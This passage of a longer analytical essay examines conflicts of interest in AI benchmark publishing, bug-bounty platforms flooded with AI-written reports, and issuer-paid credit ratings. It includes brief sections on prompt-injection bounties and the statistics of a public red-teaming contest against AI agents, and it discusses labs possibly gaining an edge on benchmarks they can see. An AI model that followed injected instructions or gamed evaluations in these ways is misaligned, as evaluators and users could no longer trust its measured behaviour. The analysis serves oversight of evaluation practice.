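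Surge AI and Mercor publish benchmarks and also sell expert human work to AI companies. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* says these benchmarks help the two companies sell research, data or evaluation products, whereas Arena's ranking is the core of its business. If so, concern for reputation protects readers of Surge's and Mercor's benchmarks less than it protects readers of Arena's ranking. Arena could be ruined if its ranking were discredited, while Surge might lose some useful publicity over a discredited benchmark and still keep most of its main business.

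### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-known case of a lab paying for a test of its own models. Epoch AI, a research group, hired mathematicians to write several hundred difficult problems and announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the work and, as Branford and Kraft recount, the two organisations had agreed to keep this secret until OpenAI released its o3 model.

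On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had passed 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians hadn't been properly told who was paying, and the press covered the story.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. He said OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark, including solutions, apart from a held-out set. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 problems.

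Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That is a fair criticism of the secrecy, because readers in December couldn't allow for a conflict they didn't know about. But it goes too far in dismissing the score, since nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI could still have gained an advantage without breaking its promise, for example by trying several versions or settings on the problems and reporting the best result.

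In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. The difference therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score, if any, came from seeing the problems early.

Comparing results on the held-out problems with results on the rest would be a better test. With 50 held-out problems, 250 others and a model that solves about a quarter of them, the margin of error on the difference is

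1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.25 × 0.75/250) ≈ 13 percentage points

A 20-point advantage would probably show up, but a 5-point one probably wouldn't, even though it could easily put one lab ahead of another.

### Do publishers choose tests that favour their clients?

A publisher can change a ranking by changing its tests, without touching any model's answers. The effect on the gap between two models is simple to calculate:

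change in the gap = weight moved × (gap on the new test − gap on the old test)

If a publisher moves 10% of an index's total weight from a test on which two models tie to one on which the first leads by 10 points, the first model gains one point relative to the second. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, one point separated first place (Claude Opus 5.5, with 58) from second (GPT-6 Astra, with 57).

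The table uses the weights that Artificial Analysis publishes for the current index and groups the tests by who made them.

| Maker of the test | Tests | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis itself | AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience | 30% |
| Companies that sell AI products, software or data, alone or with others | FrontierCode (Cognition), HLE-Diamond (based on the exam Scale helped to create), AutomationBench (Zapier), GDP.pdf (Surge AI) | 35% |
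| Others | Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt | 35% |

Tests written by outside companies can be good, since a business that sells coding agents knows what those agents get wrong. But a promise that no provider can pay to change the method doesn't address the interests of the companies that write the tests.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much the choice of tests can matter. OpenAI's president called the model a "generational leap", but it scored 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. 서 (2026) reported in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* that users were questioning Artificial Analysis' index, which South Korea's government had used to judge entrants to a national AI programme. Artificial Analysis then changed the index twice in less than a week.

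| Index version | Date in September 2026 | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | At launch | 0 points | Joint fifth |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 4 points | Second |
| 4.3 | By 9 September | 6 points | Joint first |

Astra stayed the same, but changing the tests changed its score by six points. In January the founders had said that repeated runs kept the index accurate to within about one point, but that margin covers only random variation on a fixed set of tests.

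Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had planned the new tests for months and had held updates back to keep the index stable during major launches. Version 4.2 removed a science test that the best models had nearly mastered, and raised the share of private tests from 20% to 40% to make gaming harder. In a post announcing version 4.3, it said each change "stands on its own merits".

The details partly support this. Two Anthropic models led AA-Briefcase, the largest addition to version 4.2. The changes in version 4.3 were more favorable to OpenAI. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra scored 59% on the new Terminal-Bench against 40% for its predecessor, and 69% against 60% on AutomationBench. Version 5 then dropped GDPval-AA, one of the tests on which Astra had done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also put an Anthropic model in first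 place.

No source identifies OpenAI as a customer of Artificial Analysis, so the episode isn't evidence that a client got favourable tests. Criticism of the index more likely explains the timing. That would still be a concern, because if the company changes the index whenever a score surprises people, the index will tend to confirm what they already believe. Artificial Analysis could plausibly favour clients through its choice of tests, but this is undocumented. The company could make any favouritism easier to check by publishing every model's scores under the old and new versions side by side.

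Open-weight models lost ground in the same way. With version 5, their gap to the leading closed model widened from 3 points to 12, as private material rose to 60% of the index. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, or the new tests may demand skills those models lack. Closed labs have more money to spend on private benchmarking, but the wider gap alone doesn't show whether the publisher favoured them or measured the models more accurately.

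### Do clients see the tests or the scores early?

FrontierMath documents early access to questions, while Artificial Analysis sells early access to scores. A lab that buys private benchmarking can test several candidate models before release and then release the best one, much as on Arena. Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release. A fresh run would remove the luck from the winning score, but the lab would still benefit from having picked the model that best suits the index.

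Keeping a test private is hard because a publisher usually has to send its questions to the lab's servers, where the lab could record them. When Scale launched SEAL in 2024, it said it would limit entries from developers that might have seen the questions in their logs. The anonymous accounts at Artificial Analysis should also help, because a lab can't easily tell the test questions from ordinary traffic. The company has published only 10% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It is unknown whether its paying customers learn more about the private questions than other labs do.

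### Do new versions and categories chase attention?

Artificial Analysis releases new versions often. It launched version 4 in January 2026 and version 4.1 on 16 June, and made a minor update on 6 August. Two more versions followed in September and version 5 in October. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 after the August update but 51 in the results Artificial Analysis gave for version 4.3. A reader who compared the two scores might think the model had got much worse.

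Each new version and each new model gives the company something to announce. Artificial Analysis' *Articles* shows 12 posts between 14 September and 6 October, nine of them about newly released models. The company has also added rankings for coding agents, robotics and other specialities. More categories mean more winners, and a lab that comes first in one has a reason to publicise the ranking.

There is also a good scientific reason to keep changing the tests. Esposito and Zhang describe how much a question helps to distinguish between models as

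usefulness = closeness of its difficulty to the best models' ability × (1 − exposure)

where exposure runs from 0 for a question that developers have had no chance to prepare for to 1 for one that they have fully anticipated. As models improve and questions leak, both factors fall, so a publisher that never changed its tests would end up measuring very little. This can happen quickly. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the top three models scored 79, 78 and 75 on an early version of a robotics test, and the company was already writing harder tasks.

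Artificial Analysis's revisions are documented, but attention is only a plausible motive for them. The company says it delayed updates during major launches, which counts somewhat against that motive, although it released version 4.2 just after the biggest launch of the month. With version 5 it introduced a separate Progress Index that follows models on one continuous scale. This could make scores comparable over time, and a publisher interested only in headlines would have little reason to build it.

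### Do data sellers design tests that advertise their data?

A company that sells expert-written training data benefits when a benchmark shows that models still need experts. Surge's GDP.pdf asks models to answer questions about long professional documents. When Artificial Analysis added it to the index, the best result was 33.2%, which suggests that models fail at this work two times out of three.

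Much depends on the scoring rule. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or nearly 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. If every task had the average number of criteria and a model's errors were independent, then

share of tasks passed = (share of criteria met)^12.75

If errors were independent, a model that met 92% of the criteria would pass only about a third of the tasks. Errors tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the true share of criteria met is probably lower than 92%. Still, the same answers could produce a headline about impressive progress or one about widespread failure, depending on whether it reports criteria met or tasks passed.

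The strict rule is defensible because a lawyer or an accountant may not be able to use a document with even one serious mistake. It also suits a company that sells help with the remaining mistakes. Reporting both figures would let readers decide which matters for their work. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, is in a similar position. According to its *AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey on the current version of a legal test that gives no credit to an answer containing a material hallucination.

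Esposito and Zhang's pay data show why the same company so often both writes tests and sells data. The data come from micro1, which supplies professionals for both AI training and AI evaluation. Most of these professionals earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The few experts who can write questions that the best models get wrong can also write valuable training examples. Esposito and Zhang conclude that good evaluation needs scarce experts. That conclusion favors micro1's business, though it may well be right.

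The most direct evidence here is a comment from Sacra, an outside analyst, that benchmarks help Surge and Mercor make sales. It supports the idea that the benchmarks work as marketing, but it doesn't show that either company made a test harder or scored it more strictly to sell data.

### Bad results for likely customers

Artificial Analysis has published figures that a company anxious to please labs might have left out. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

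hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

The hallucination rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. If each model answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol would answer 460 of the rest wrongly and decline to answer 40. Astra would answer 255 wrongly and decline 245. Most tests count only correct answers, so guessing doesn't lower a model's score. The founders said they wanted to change that incentive, and the hallucination rate now counts for 5% of the Intelligence Index.

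Any large lab might buy private benchmarking, so publishing a rate of 92% is evidence against the simplest kind of favouritism. However, Artificial Analysis presented Astra's result favourably, announcing that it "Hallucinates half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol", which is close to true but draws attention away from how often Astra still guessed, about half the time. The same article reported Astra's decline on GDPval-AA under its own heading.

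OpenAI, which had paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, announced a score of 25% for o3. Epoch AI later published a score of about 10% for the released version. If Epoch AI had wanted to protect OpenAI, it could have left the higher figure unchallenged.

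## Do bounty and contest platforms reward findings or volume?

Outsiders choose what to test on a bounty platform, whereas Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI choose their own tests. The outsiders earn a reward only if they find a real fault, which should discourage empty activity. But the platform may charge for something else, such as the number of reports it has to read, and a report can take far less work to send than to check.

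### From report to reward

A company publishes a scope, which lists the systems outsiders may attack and the kinds of fault it will pay for. Researchers look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and report each one. Someone then has to triage the report, which means repeating the researcher's steps and deciding whether the flaw is real, new and within the scope. If the report passes, the company pays a reward. Disclosure programmes work in much the same way, but many pay nothing.

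Rewards rise steeply with the severity of the flaw. *Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a price list from the French platform YesWeHack, suggests £250 for a minor flaw in a well-defended system and £10,000 for a critical one. This gives researchers good reason to describe minor flaws as critical.

Triage also involves judgement. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examined 9,942 published reports from 316 programmes and found that nearly identical reports could get different verdicts. Researchers with stronger reputations did slightly better, so a count of valid reports partly reflects who sent them.

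### Which fees grow with the number of reports?

Most platforms charge a subscription, and some add fees that depend on use. Revenue from triage fees grows with every report, good or bad, while revenue from a share of payouts grows only when a customer accepts and pays for a report.

YesWeHack's yearly licences cost £27,000 with triage of up to 100 reports, £95,000 with up to 1,000 and £380,000 with up to 5,000. It takes no commission on rewards. Bugcrowd, an American platform, charges $3,588 a year for a disclosure programme covering 15 submissions and $11,988 for one covering 75, according to its marketplace listing, *Crowdsourced Security Platform for Pen Testing, Bug Bounty, and More*.

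HackerOne's list price is $500,000 a year, plus a charge if a customer's rewards exceed the amount it committed. Much of that extra charge may be reward money passed on to researchers. Many customers probably pay less than the list price, since Vendr, a software-buying firm, says platform fees typically range from $20,000 to over $200,000 a year. Penetrify, another security vendor, says in a guide that HackerOne is also commonly reported to take about 5% of payouts, but that figure is second-hand.

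The choice of fee matters when one programme attracts many poor reports and another attracts fewer, better ones. The table compares the two programmes under YesWeHack's prices and under a 5% share of payouts with an average reward of £1,000.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share that are valid | 5% | 20% |
| Real findings | 50 | 60 |
| Licence with triage | £95,000 | £49,000 |
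| Licence cost per real finding | £1,900 | £817 |
| 5% of payouts | £2,500 | £3,000 |

Programme B finds more real flaws, but programme A brings in almost twice as much licence income. The share of payouts is only £500 higher for B.

However, profit also depends on the cost of reading all those reports. In *Agents vs. agents*, Elastic, a software company with a bounty programme on HackerOne, says a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At 45 minutes each, A takes 750 hours and B takes 225. If staff cost more than about £88 an hour, A's extra 525 hours would cost more than its extra £46,000 of income. A platform that has already sold a yearly quota also saves money on every bad report it prevents. It gains from high volume only when the customer needs a bigger licence.

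AI triage would weaken that restraint. Elastic built a system that checks a typical report for about $2. It agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. If 70% of reports deserve rejection, a system that rejected everything would agree 70% of the time, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. But if a platform could triage for £2 a report and kept its prices the same, it would earn about £45,000 more from programme A than from B. Competition might force prices down first.

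### Why researchers send reports they haven't checked

The researchers' own incentives produce bad reports even when the platform has no interest in volume. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, modelled a hacker who finds possible flaws and can spend time checking them before sending them in:

hacker's payoff = bounty × valid reports − value of time × (time searching + time checking)

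Checking removes false alarms but doesn't produce any valid reports, and hackers lose nothing by submitting a false alarm. They therefore profit most by not checking at all.

The organisation bears the cost. In the paper's numerical example, a valid report is worth 10, processing any report costs 1, one possible flaw in five is real, and the organisation does best with a bounty of 2.07. From 100 unchecked reports it gains

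20 × (10 − 2.07) − 100 = 58.6

If the hackers had removed all 80 false alarms first, the organisation would have processed only 20 reports and gained 138.6. Checking is worth 80 to the organisation but adds nothing to the hackers' pay.

Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only people whose past reports were valid often enough. A rate limit caps how many reports each person can send in a given period. A validation reward, which the paper itself proposes, can pay more for valid reports and deduct money for invalid ones.

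| Policy | Organisation's gain if all hackers check equally well | Gain if half are much worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Validation reward | 69% | 52% |

The validation reward does best with a mixed group of hackers because each one can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas a threshold holds everyone to the same standard. A rate limit is the riskiest policy because a slightly wrong setting can suppress valid reports. If bounties are too low, any of these policies can drive hackers away.

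These percentages come from parameters the researchers chose. The model also includes only hackers and an organisation, with no platform, so it can't show whether a platform paid per report would offer its customers weaker filters.

HackerOne's early record suggests that it wasn't interested only in traffic, because it built tools to reduce invalid submissions. According to company figures cited by Laszka and colleagues, 54% of its submissions were invalid before it began tackling the problem in 2015. It then gave customers accuracy thresholds and rate limits, and said these had cut the share to around 25%.

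A score threshold can't screen newcomers, because they have no record. The software project Node.js bars HackerOne users whose past reports score too low but admits new researchers, so someone with a poor score could get around the threshold by opening a new account.

### The flood of AI-written reports

The hackers in the 2016 model had to spend time finding each possible flaw, but AI models have made that much quicker. Submissions to HackerOne rose 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026, while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. For every 100 reports customers received the year before, they now received about 44 that were exploitable, up from 25, and 132 that were not, up from 75. The share of vulnerabilities rated high or critical also rose, to 32%, so the extra reports were still valuable.

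The remaining 75% are not all false, since they can include accurate reports of a flaw that someone else reported first. Writing as HackerOne's head of operations in *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee says duplicates are more common when a programme covers open-source code, because several researchers run AI scanners on the same files. HackerOne's current figure can't be compared directly with the 25% from a decade ago, which was the share of invalid reports.

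Some programmes have fared much worse than the average. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Its AI rejects roughly 70% of the reports it analyses, even though HackerOne's AI has already filtered them. GitHub has seen a sharp increase in submissions that show no real security impact. Google suspended its bounty for open-source software in October 2026 and said the vast majority of automated submissions weren't valid (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*).

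AI has also made bad reports harder to recognise, because a detailed report may no longer be a sign that its author did some work. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that those involving AI were more complete but not necessarily more valid. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (code or instructions for triggering the bug) and 5.1% of other reproducers.

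Lee admits that at HackerOne "an increase in report volume was a signal worth celebrating". The company has since made researchers responsible for whatever their tools write, added enforcement, helped customers reduce noise at no extra charge and suspended one of its own submission channels. A platform chasing volume would not behave this way, and if HackerOne does take a share of payouts, it has less reason to chase volume. Its chief executive said payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*), which is well below the rise in submissions.

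Customers can't keep up even with the valid reports. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) found that the backlog of these had grown by 131%.

### Why curl stopped paying

Curl, a free program for transferring data, has many billions of installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the project's bug bounty had uncovered about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000. That is roughly $1,150 each, a low price for such widely used software.

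Reading all the other reports was the main burden. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include one report that described a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. According to LWN, a technology news site, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 curl announced the end of the bounty, and it stopped paying on 1 February.

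The reports kept coming after the money was removed, which shows that people will send them for other reasons, such as building a reputation. The reports also got better. In October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) called them "typically accurate and correct", though far too wordy. Removing the money may not have caused the improvement, because AI tools were improving over the same months.

Accurate reports have also been a burden for curl's maintainers, because many describe ordinary bugs or minor vulnerabilities and each takes hours or days to assess. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions over the last few years quickly turned out to be below high severity. The maintainers were so overloaded that from 26 October they asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone could help. Curl now keeps only serious flaws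 private, on HackerOne, which it had left in February.

In November an automated scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the service rated 44 of them low and one medium. Curl had asked for the scan, and nobody earned a bounty from it. But on a platform that charges by the report, those 45 reports would use nearly half of a 100-report licence, while a flaw that let attackers into millions of machines would use only one report.

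### Many flaws found, few exploited or fixed

Far more security flaws are recorded than attackers exploit, according to figures from outside the bounty platforms. Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be around 1,400 of the 100,000.

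The other 98.6% aren't necessarily harmless. If the exploited share has held steady while the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovers can let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

A reported flaw may also stay unfixed for a long time. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). In the project's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). Some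 of the others may have been reported recently, and the ledger may not cover all 129,000, but the number of verified flaws is clearly a poor measure of how much safer the software has become.

### Bounties for flaws in AI systems

AI companies also pay outsiders to find faults in their models. One common fault is prompt injection, in which text a model reads, such as an email, tricks it into following an attacker's instructions. According to HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, valid reports about AI systems rose 210% in a year.

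Companies have opened more AI systems to testing, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean the systems are weaker. HackerOne's chief executive told Zorz that programmes covering AI had doubled in two years, while valid reports about AI had risen 222%. If both figures cover the same two years, reports per programme rose by about 61%.

Validity is also harder to define for a model than for ordinary software. A software bug usually reappears every time someone repeats the steps, but a model may give a harmful answer once and refuse the next nine times. The company has to decide how often a failure must recur before it counts, and a lower threshold produces more findings.

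### What does a contest's total measure?

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public red-teaming contests, in which people try to make AI models misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants in one past contest competed for money and that their submissions fed into benchmarks and live leaderboards. Successful attacks are therefore useful to Gray Swan after the contest ends, and a large number of them makes good publicity.

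Some of these contests are partly funded by the companies whose models are under attack. Reflection is co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty that includes its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the bounty "the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date". Like OpenAI with FrontierMath, Reflection is paying for a test of its own model, but it shares the cost with rival labs that would object if the rules favoured Beam.

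*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of one large contest on Gray Swan's platform, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several leading labs. Over two weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models. They held 271,588 chats and made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 12.8% per submission, or 3.2% per chat. The per-chat rate is lower because participants could practise before submitting.

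Neither rate shows how often these models fail in ordinary use. Participants were trying to cause failures and could learn from each attempt, while most users never attack a model at all. For failures caused by attacks, the ordinary rate is

failure rate = share of tasks that contain an attack × chance that the attack works

If one task in 100,000 contained an attack as effective as the average submission, a 12.8% success rate would cause about 1.3 failures per million tasks.

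A determined attacker can keep trying, though. If each chat had an independent 3.2% chance of success, 50 chats would give about an 80% chance of at least one success. Based on the same contest, a model may therefore be fairly safe for someone summarising their own notes but unsafe for a bank whose customers include criminals.

The total of 8,648 also depends on how many people took part and for how long. Twice as many participants might have produced twice as many successes without any model being weaker. Comparisons between models in the same contest are more informative. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant so that people wouldn't all attack the same famous model. They also removed duplicates before publishing the total, although keeping them would have made it larger.

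## What happened to credit ratings when issuers paid for them?

Credit rating agencies have charged the companies they rate for about half a century, and researchers have compared those agencies' ratings with earlier ratings, with rival agencies' ratings and with later defaults. Outsiders can't yet check whether paying customers do better on AI leaderboards, because the operators don't publish who pays or how much.

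### What a bond rating is and who uses it

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and the borrower is called the issuer. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay. S&P, one of the two largest agencies, uses a scale that runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step is called a notch. BBB− and above count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

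A better rating usually lowers the interest the issuer pays, and it can also determine who may buy the bond. Many pension funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, and the amount of capital insurance companies need depends on the ratings of what they own.

Ratings were useful before any rule relied on them. John Moody sold the first ones in a printed volume in 1909, and *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they changed bond yields, the returns that investors demand. *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014) dates the main steps in US regulators' later reliance on ratings to 1931, when banks had to start valuing low-rated bonds at market prices; 1936, when regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds; and 1975, when the Securities and Exchange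 Commission (SEC) began designating the agencies whose ratings counted for its rules.

For decades investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, give two reasons why this changed. Photocopiers let investors copy a manual instead of buying one. Then the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 made investors nervous, so issuers became keener to have someone vouch for their debt. Moody's switched to charging issuers that year, and S&P followed in July 1974. Free AI leaderboards have much the same problem as the copied manuals, because people can use them without paying.

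### What changed when S&P switched

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and the two often rated the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this overlap to separate the effect of charging issuers from the effect of changes in the economy. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose until there was no difference.

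The rise was small on average. For bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang and colleagues estimated it at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category and the rest had not changed. It lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year for the average bond. But the rise was concentrated in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees and in those of weaker issuers, which had more to gain from a better grade. A uniform change in S&P's standards wouldn't produce that pattern.

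Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined both agencies' switches and found that issuer-paid ratings became better and earlier predictors of default than investor-paid ones. When an issuer-paid agency gave the higher rating, the company tended to be more profitable later. The paper attributes this to issuers sharing more private information with agencies they have contracts with.

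Both findings could be true, because Jiang and colleagues measured S&P's ratings against Moody's. S&P may have been too lenient after 1974 or too strict before. Its switch to charging issuers is good evidence that who pays affects a rating, but it doesn't settle whether the new ratings were less accurate. AI evaluators could make a similar argument, since a lab that pays for private tests may also give them better access to its models.

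### Did a third agency make ratings worse?

Fitch was much smaller until it began expanding in the late 1990s. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the two halves of Becker and Milbourn's sample, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in most kinds of transport.

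Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded to competition. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

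Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute that competition caused the higher ratings. They argue that some hidden feature of an industry could affect both its ratings and Fitch's market share. For instance, companies in one industry might become sounder and also more interested in hiring a third agency. Fitch's share and the ratings from S&P and Moody's would then rise together, even if the two older agencies hadn't relaxed their standards. When Bae and colleagues controlled for hidden industry effects, they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

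Becker and Milbourn anticipated part of this objection. They controlled for fixed differences between industries and found that Fitch's growth wasn't related to an industry's profitability or its demand for debt. They also repeated the test using the growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 share alone. These checks make the simplest versions of the objection less likely, but they can't rule out every hidden cause.

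A later study examined countries other than the United States, because S&P and Moody's held so much of the US market that their power there varied little. According to a summary by HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work, global agencies gave more inflated ratings after losing market power, which supports Becker and Milbourn. However, when S&P began rating insurance companies, a market that a single agency had dominated, it applied stricter standards than the incumbent. In their 2017 review, Bae and colleagues call the effect of competition on corporate ratings an open question, though Bae is a party to the dispute. This evidence is too uncertain to predict how competition would affect AI leaderboards.

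### Ratings that departed from the agency's own model

The evidence is stronger for the complex products at the centre of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. To make a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank bundles loans or bonds into a pool and sells slices of the income. Investors in the top slice get their money first, and those in the bottom slice take the first losses. A rating agency's model estimates how much of the pool could fail in an extremely bad scenario. If the answer is 30%, the safest 70% of the deal can earn a AAA rating:

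AAA share allowed by the model = 1 − loss rate in the AAA scenario

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared that figure with the share actually rated AAA in 916 CDOs, using data from one of the three major agencies. The figures below come from their 2009 draft.

| CDOs, grouped by the share the model allowed | AAA share in the model | AAA share issued | Difference |
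|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% | 26.8 points |
| All 916 | about 63% | about 75% | 12.1 points |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | 85.3% | about 0 |

The agency adjusted 84% of the deals upwards. The deals that looked weakest in the model got the largest upward adjustments, so very different pools ended up with fairly similar AAA shares. Griffin and Tang checked whether experienced managers, insurance or other protections justified the larger AAA shares, and found they didn't. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades.

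In the draft, Griffin and Tang also found that until April 2007 nearly all of the AAA deals met only the agency's default limit for AA. They estimated that the average AAA slice would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits.

The agencies had said in public documents that committees could depart from the models. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that almost nobody had foreseen the collapse, and that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. A surprise housing crash could explain why so many CDOs failed, but not why those with the largest adjustments did worse than the others. Still, the study has no data on fees, so it doesn't show whether the agencies wanted to please clients or made bad judgements that happened to suit them.

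Issuers could also have inflated CDO ratings by shopping for the most lenient agency, without any agency lowering its standards. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* tested this by comparing AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P with slices rated by only one. If issuers had merely dropped the harsher agency, the slices with two AAA ratings should have been safer, but they defaulted more often. The agencies also made upward adjustments when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which looks more like catering to issuers.

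### Clients that also buy other services

Indian rating agencies are the closest match to an AI evaluator that sells analytics to the labs it ranks. They also sell consulting, risk management and data analysis, and since 2010 they have had to disclose how much of each client's payments is for services other than ratings. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) combined these disclosures with ratings of 7,083 companies, 473 of which had bought such services.

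Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year, because large, sound companies may buy more consulting and would get better ratings anyway. An agency that sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than the other agencies did, and the difference grew with the amount paid.

Default rates suggest that the better ratings were not deserved. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services from the agencies were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year, when the average default rate was 3.8%. If the agencies had used their closer contact to discover hidden strengths, these customers should have defaulted less often.

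The study has two main weaknesses. Its comparison works only for companies that bought services from some of the agencies that rated them but not others, and such companies may be unusual. Companies might also have preferred to buy consulting from whichever agency already rated them most generously, so the high ratings could have led to the sales rather than the reverse. Baghai and Becker think this is implausible but can't rule it out.

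Even so, the result weakens the argument that an AI evaluator with many customers has little reason to please any one of them. In the Indian data, the average company that bought other services provided only 0.05% of its agency's revenue. An analyst or salesperson can still care about keeping a client that matters little to the agency as a whole.

Researchers could try the same comparison in AI by checking whether a lab's models do better with the evaluators it pays than with those it doesn't. But Arena and Artificial Analysis could disagree for good reasons because they measure different things, whereas rating agencies all grade the same thing. The comparison would also need the kind of disclosure that India requires. Baghai and Becker (2018) argue in *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* that such data would let outsiders assess the risk of bias in individual ratings.

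### When a downgrade costs the client money

Agencies have argued that inaccurate ratings were confined to CDOs and similar products because these were so complex. Herpfer and Maturana's *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* tested this claim on ordinary company loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating.

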